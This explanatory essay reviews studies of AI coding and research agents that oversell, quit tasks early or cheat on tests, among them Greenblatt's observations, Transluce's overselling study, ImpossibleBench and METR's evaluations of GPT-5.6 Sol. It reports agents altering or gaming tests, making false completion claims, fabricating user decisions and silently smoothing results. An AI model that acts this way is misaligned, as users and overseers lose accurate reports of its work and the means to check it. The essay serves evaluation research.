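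That does not show that the agent could have done the missing work. When Greenblatt explicitly told Opus 4.5 to remove the old functions and use the new ones everywhere, it again did only part of the job without saying so, and it needed several more reminders. A user who replied to his post reported that Opus 4.6 would call a proper fix too much work and patch over the problem, but when made to undo the patch, it produced the proper fix, usually in less time. However, it had never finished a change that affected more than about a hundred places in the code. The quick recovery is good evidence of unused ability, while the failure on very large changes looks more like a capability limit.

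Greenblatt's attempts to fix the problem come closer to an elicitation test. Telling the model to be thorough often failed. He had more success with a checklist, a reviewer, and software that kept the agent running until it output a confirmation that it had gone through the whole list, though this confirmation was sometimes false. Splitting the work into smaller tasks also helped. The final setup mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it made runs slower and output bloated. The model did not change, and a checklist contains no solutions, so some of the earlier omissions were degraded output. Smaller tasks may also have compensated for a real weakness in handling large ones. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps.

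Greenblatt concedes that for many of his examples it is unclear how much a lack of ability was to blame. A model that relaxes a difficult constraint may not have understood why the constraint mattered. He is also wary of models' explanations of their own behaviour. Opus 4.5 once agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, but he doubts that this is much better evidence than another model's interpretation of the same log.

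### Replies to Greenblatt

One employee of an AI laboratory, who sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned, did not dispute the observations but objected that they gave too negative a picture. He said that current models do not scheme against their training or strategically cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit to mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure about the cover-ups. The two were partly discussing different things, since a model with no long-term plan to deceive can still regularly produce misleading reports.

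Others saw more room for innocent error. Greenblatt had written that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. A commenter replied that a manager who sees a hundred junior programmers make the same beginner's mistake does not conclude that young people are dishonest. The comparison is fair for mistakes in the work, since an agent often starts a session with no memory of earlier sessions, but it is weaker when the agent contradicts an error message it has just read, because it needs no experience to avoid doing that. Another commenter warned that innocent error might be the more serious problem, because poor work by an agent that is trying hard is harder to notice than an obviously skipped step.

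### Training incentives and forecasts

Greenblatt believes that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks caused most of this behaviour. He tentatively guesses that it rewarded models for skipping parts of a task they might visibly get wrong, without mentioning the omission. A length penalty, or training software that cut off runs when they filled the context window, could have trained a model to stop early. He calls the resulting tendency apparent-success-seeking, and suspects that it consists of many separate habits that worked well in training.

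This is the incentive created by graders who cannot detect omissions, as described earlier, and it fits what the agents skipped. But Greenblatt is an outsider guessing about Anthropic's training. He has no checkpoints, audit of reward scores or version of the model trained without the suspect reward. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window ran out. A training penalty could explain this, but so could a sensible strategy of finishing before the record of its work was lost.

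He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks that push future models as hard as his tasks pushed Opus 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling, which means reporting work as more complete or successful than it is. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.

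### Overselling in real coding sessions

Greenblatt's account inspired a larger study of ordinary use, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). The research organisation took about 8,600 sessions from its own programmers and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of agent sessions recorded by open-source developers. A language model, Opus 5, judged each session against written rules.

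The rules count a claim as overselling if it would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work and the agent could easily have made an accurate statement instead. For example, an agent that never ran the tests could have said so. The second condition makes the measure useful here because it limits the count to sessions where the agent could have reported more accurately. The measure doesn't show whether the agent could have done better work.

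Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. In 1.8% of sessions it was severe, meaning blatant or likely to have serious consequences. In one severe case, a planning agent was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions, but a broken tool returned empty replies, and the agent recorded sixteen decisions the user had never made.

The 34.7% also includes much milder cases. The judge counted unsupported claims about minor parts of the task, even if the agent later corrected itself. One agent successfully tested other features of a website but also listed a new menu link as verified, although it could not see the link, which was on a page behind a sign-in. Transluce also took more care over the severe cases. While refining the rules for them, it had a second model argue that the behaviour was absent. The 1.8% is therefore more reliable, though it probably misses some severe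 cases because Transluce counted only those provable from the log alone.

The judge found overselling in 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions and severe overselling in 0.1%. The difference from SWE-chat may come from the tasks, the models or how people supervised them, and the study cannot separate these. Comparisons between models have the same problem. The rate was 34.5% for Opus 4.6 and 17.4% for the newer Opus 4.7, but there were only 46 Opus 4.7 sessions, and their users had chosen the tasks.

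Transluce decided not to measure laziness. Its researchers saw agents that seemed to avoid part of a task or could easily have checked more, but they found it hard to prove neglect from a log. Researchers can check a false statement against the log, but to test whether an agent neglected something, they need another run to see what it could have done instead.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

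Another approach is to give agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. It told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

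On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test was altered, and 54% when the researchers instead added a test that openly contradicted an existing one. The rate may have dropped because an open contradiction is easier to notice, in which case some of the passes in the first version came from honest confusion about whether the test or the specification was right. Two contradictory tests may also be harder to satisfy. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the time.

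Zhong and colleagues then changed the instructions, and in another experiment gave agents a way to end the task and call for a human. These are the cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not given |
| Stricter instructions, real projects | 66% → 54% | not given | 55% → 50% |
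| Option to call for a human, real projects | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the impossible tasks and stop. The option to call for a human reduced its performance on the original, solvable benchmark relatively little, so it did not reach the low cheating rate by giving up on everything. Its earlier cheating was therefore degraded output, because the same model could give the user an honest account of the problem even though no better program existed.

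An agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops, so the score is not the noiseless measure of a model's propensity to cheat that the researchers describe. More capable models generally had higher cheating rates, perhaps partly because they are better at cheating. The Claude models were an exception, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheating less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The success of the stricter instructions seems to conflict with the earlier METR test, in which a model kept taking shortcuts whatever the prompt said. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports 20 runs of o3 per prompt on a single task. When told "Please do not cheat", o3 still took shortcuts in 80% of runs. When the prompt said that Alzheimer's researchers would use the result and asked for no shortcuts, the rate was 70%. With so few runs, an observed 80% is compatible with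 a true rate from 58% to 92%, so the test can't rank the prompts, but it does show that none of them came close to stopping the behaviour.

The wording of the prompts may explain the different results. METR's prompts forbade cheating or asked for a legitimate solution, but did not tell the model what to do if it could not find one. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* told the model to stop and explain the fault. If the wording does explain the difference, a tester who has tried only a prohibition has not shown that the model cannot behave better. But the tasks also differed, and stricter instructions helped much less on real projects than on short problems.

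METR also asked o3 about a shortcut it had planned on another task, and in all ten replies o3 said the plan did not fit the user's intentions. But on some tasks, it reliably judged its shortcuts to be acceptable. METR excluded one task from its count because models kept using forbidden operations and it could not tell whether they were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten the rule.

### Cheating near the limit of ability

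If agents mostly cheat when they are stuck, a high rate of cheating may indicate that the tasks are too hard. Let *a* be the probability that an agent succeeds honestly and *g* the probability that it cheats if it can't. Then

cheating rate = (1 − *a*) × *g*

Suppose *g* is 0.4 on every task. The agent will cheat in 2% of runs on tasks where it succeeds honestly 95% of the time, and in 28% of runs on tasks where it succeeds honestly 30% of the time. The second rate is fourteen times the first, although the agent is equally likely to cheat when it gets stuck.

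Several results fit this account. In *ImpossibleBench*, the average rate of cheating rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit several times and get feedback on failed tests, as one would expect if failure prompts some of the cheating. Every model took shortcuts more often on Thaman's harder tasks. In METR's 2025 evaluations, o3 cheated in 0.7% of 1,087 runs on one set of tasks and in 30.4% of 128 runs on another. METR suggested that the second set might be harder, but on that set the model could also see the scoring program and was run by different software.

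Difficulty can't be the only cause. Thaman's models hardly lost any accuracy when he closed off most of the shortcuts, so they had often cheated on tasks they could do honestly. An agent may try the shortcut first because it takes less work, in which case *a* has little effect on the rate.

The formula also shows why a falling cheating rate can mislead. If a new model succeeds honestly on 95% of the tasks where its predecessor managed 30%, cheating on those tasks will fall from 28% to 2% with no change in *g*. Users will then give the new model harder work and may see the old rate again. Redwood Research's post makes this objection to claims in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. According to Greenblatt, the model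 still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. Because *a* is always zero on impossible tasks, greater ability can't lower the rate by turning stuck runs into honest successes.

A tester can check a single suspicious run by closing the loophole, telling the agent to stop and explain if it gets stuck, and running the task several more times. If the agent regularly succeeds, it had the ability and did not use it in the original run. If it regularly stops with an accurate explanation, the task is probably beyond it in that set-up, and only its earlier report was degraded. If it finds another loophole, the tester has learned little about its ability and has to repair the task again.

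### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into this problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a human expert would need for it. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

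log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* × log₂ (*H* / *t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, *b* is the steepness of the curve and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero and *p* is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR normally counts cheating as failure. METR (2026) reported what happens under two other rules as well:

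| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

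Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Suppose that it succeeds honestly in a share *s* of the runs and cheats in a share *c*. If it would have succeeded honestly in a share *q* of the cheating runs, its real success rate is

*s* + *c* × *q*

Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0, which assumes the model cheated only when it could not do the task. Counting it as success sets *q* to 1, which assumes the model could have honestly done every task it cheated on. Discarding the cheating runs sets *q* to *s*/(1 − *c*), the success rate in the honest runs. This is reasonable if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but the estimate will be too high if the model cheats more on the tasks it finds hardest.

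An invented example shows how much these assumptions can change the estimates. On tasks that take a person 16 hours, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With *b* at 0.5, these rates give time horizons of about 9, 24 and 52 hours. Because the curve is shallow, a moderate change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

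There was also little data on long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its task set to 228 that January, but only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. The estimate of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

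METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe lower bound, because cheating that METR failed to detect would count as honest success. METR also thinks its prompts and the wording of its tasks may have affected how often the model cheated. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

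Counting cheating as failure is still a sensible default for anyone who wants to know what work the model will deliver, since users can't use a result that passes a test only through cheating. It also avoids rewarding models for breaking rules. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, points out that an evaluation with loopholes penalises models that follow the evaluator's intent more closely. But a low score under this rule does not establish a capability limit. To estimate *q*, METR would have to repair the tasks and run the model again, which would work only if the model found no new ways to cheat.

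METR would not take a drop in cheating as proof that a model had improved, though less cheating would make the model easier to measure. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Greenblatt's forecasts are therefore hard to judge from rates of detected overselling alone. Someone would also have to check a sample of finished work against the reports on it.

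### Shallow effort and poor judgement in research

Failures are even harder to explain when the task is research, because there may be no test to repair. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which agents took on research questions and the original researchers rejected the results. Their rejection is good evidence that the work was poor, because they know the subject. By itself, it does not show whether the agents saw what was missing and skipped it or never saw it.

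If an agent's plan lists a control experiment that the agent then failed to run, the agent had recognised the need for the control. If the plan doesn't mention the control, a tester can start a new session and show the same model two anonymous designs, one with the control and one without. The tester should repeat this for several different studies, with the designs in random order. A model that can't reliably pick the better design probably lacks the judgement. Even a model that chooses reliably may have been unable to think of the control itself, since recognising a good design is easier than inventing one.

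The next step is to have the agent redo the study with more time and the original standard restated, but without showing it the reviewers' objections, because they would supply the judgement being tested. If several new attempts include the missing control, the first attempt was shallow. If they all run more experiments but make the same conceptual mistake, lack of effort was not the cause.

The two faults can occur together. A physics professor who wrote a paper with Claude told it to draw an uncertainty band using three named sources of variation. Claude dropped one because it considered the variation too large, then adjusted the curve to make it look smooth. The instruction named that source, so Claude can't have been unaware of the requirement, but it may have misjudged whether the variation was realistic. The smoothing is harder to excuse, because the shape of the curve was part of the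 result. Asking Claude to look for mistakes was not a dependable check here either. By that stage it no longer found any, and the professor concluded that he would have to check every step himself.
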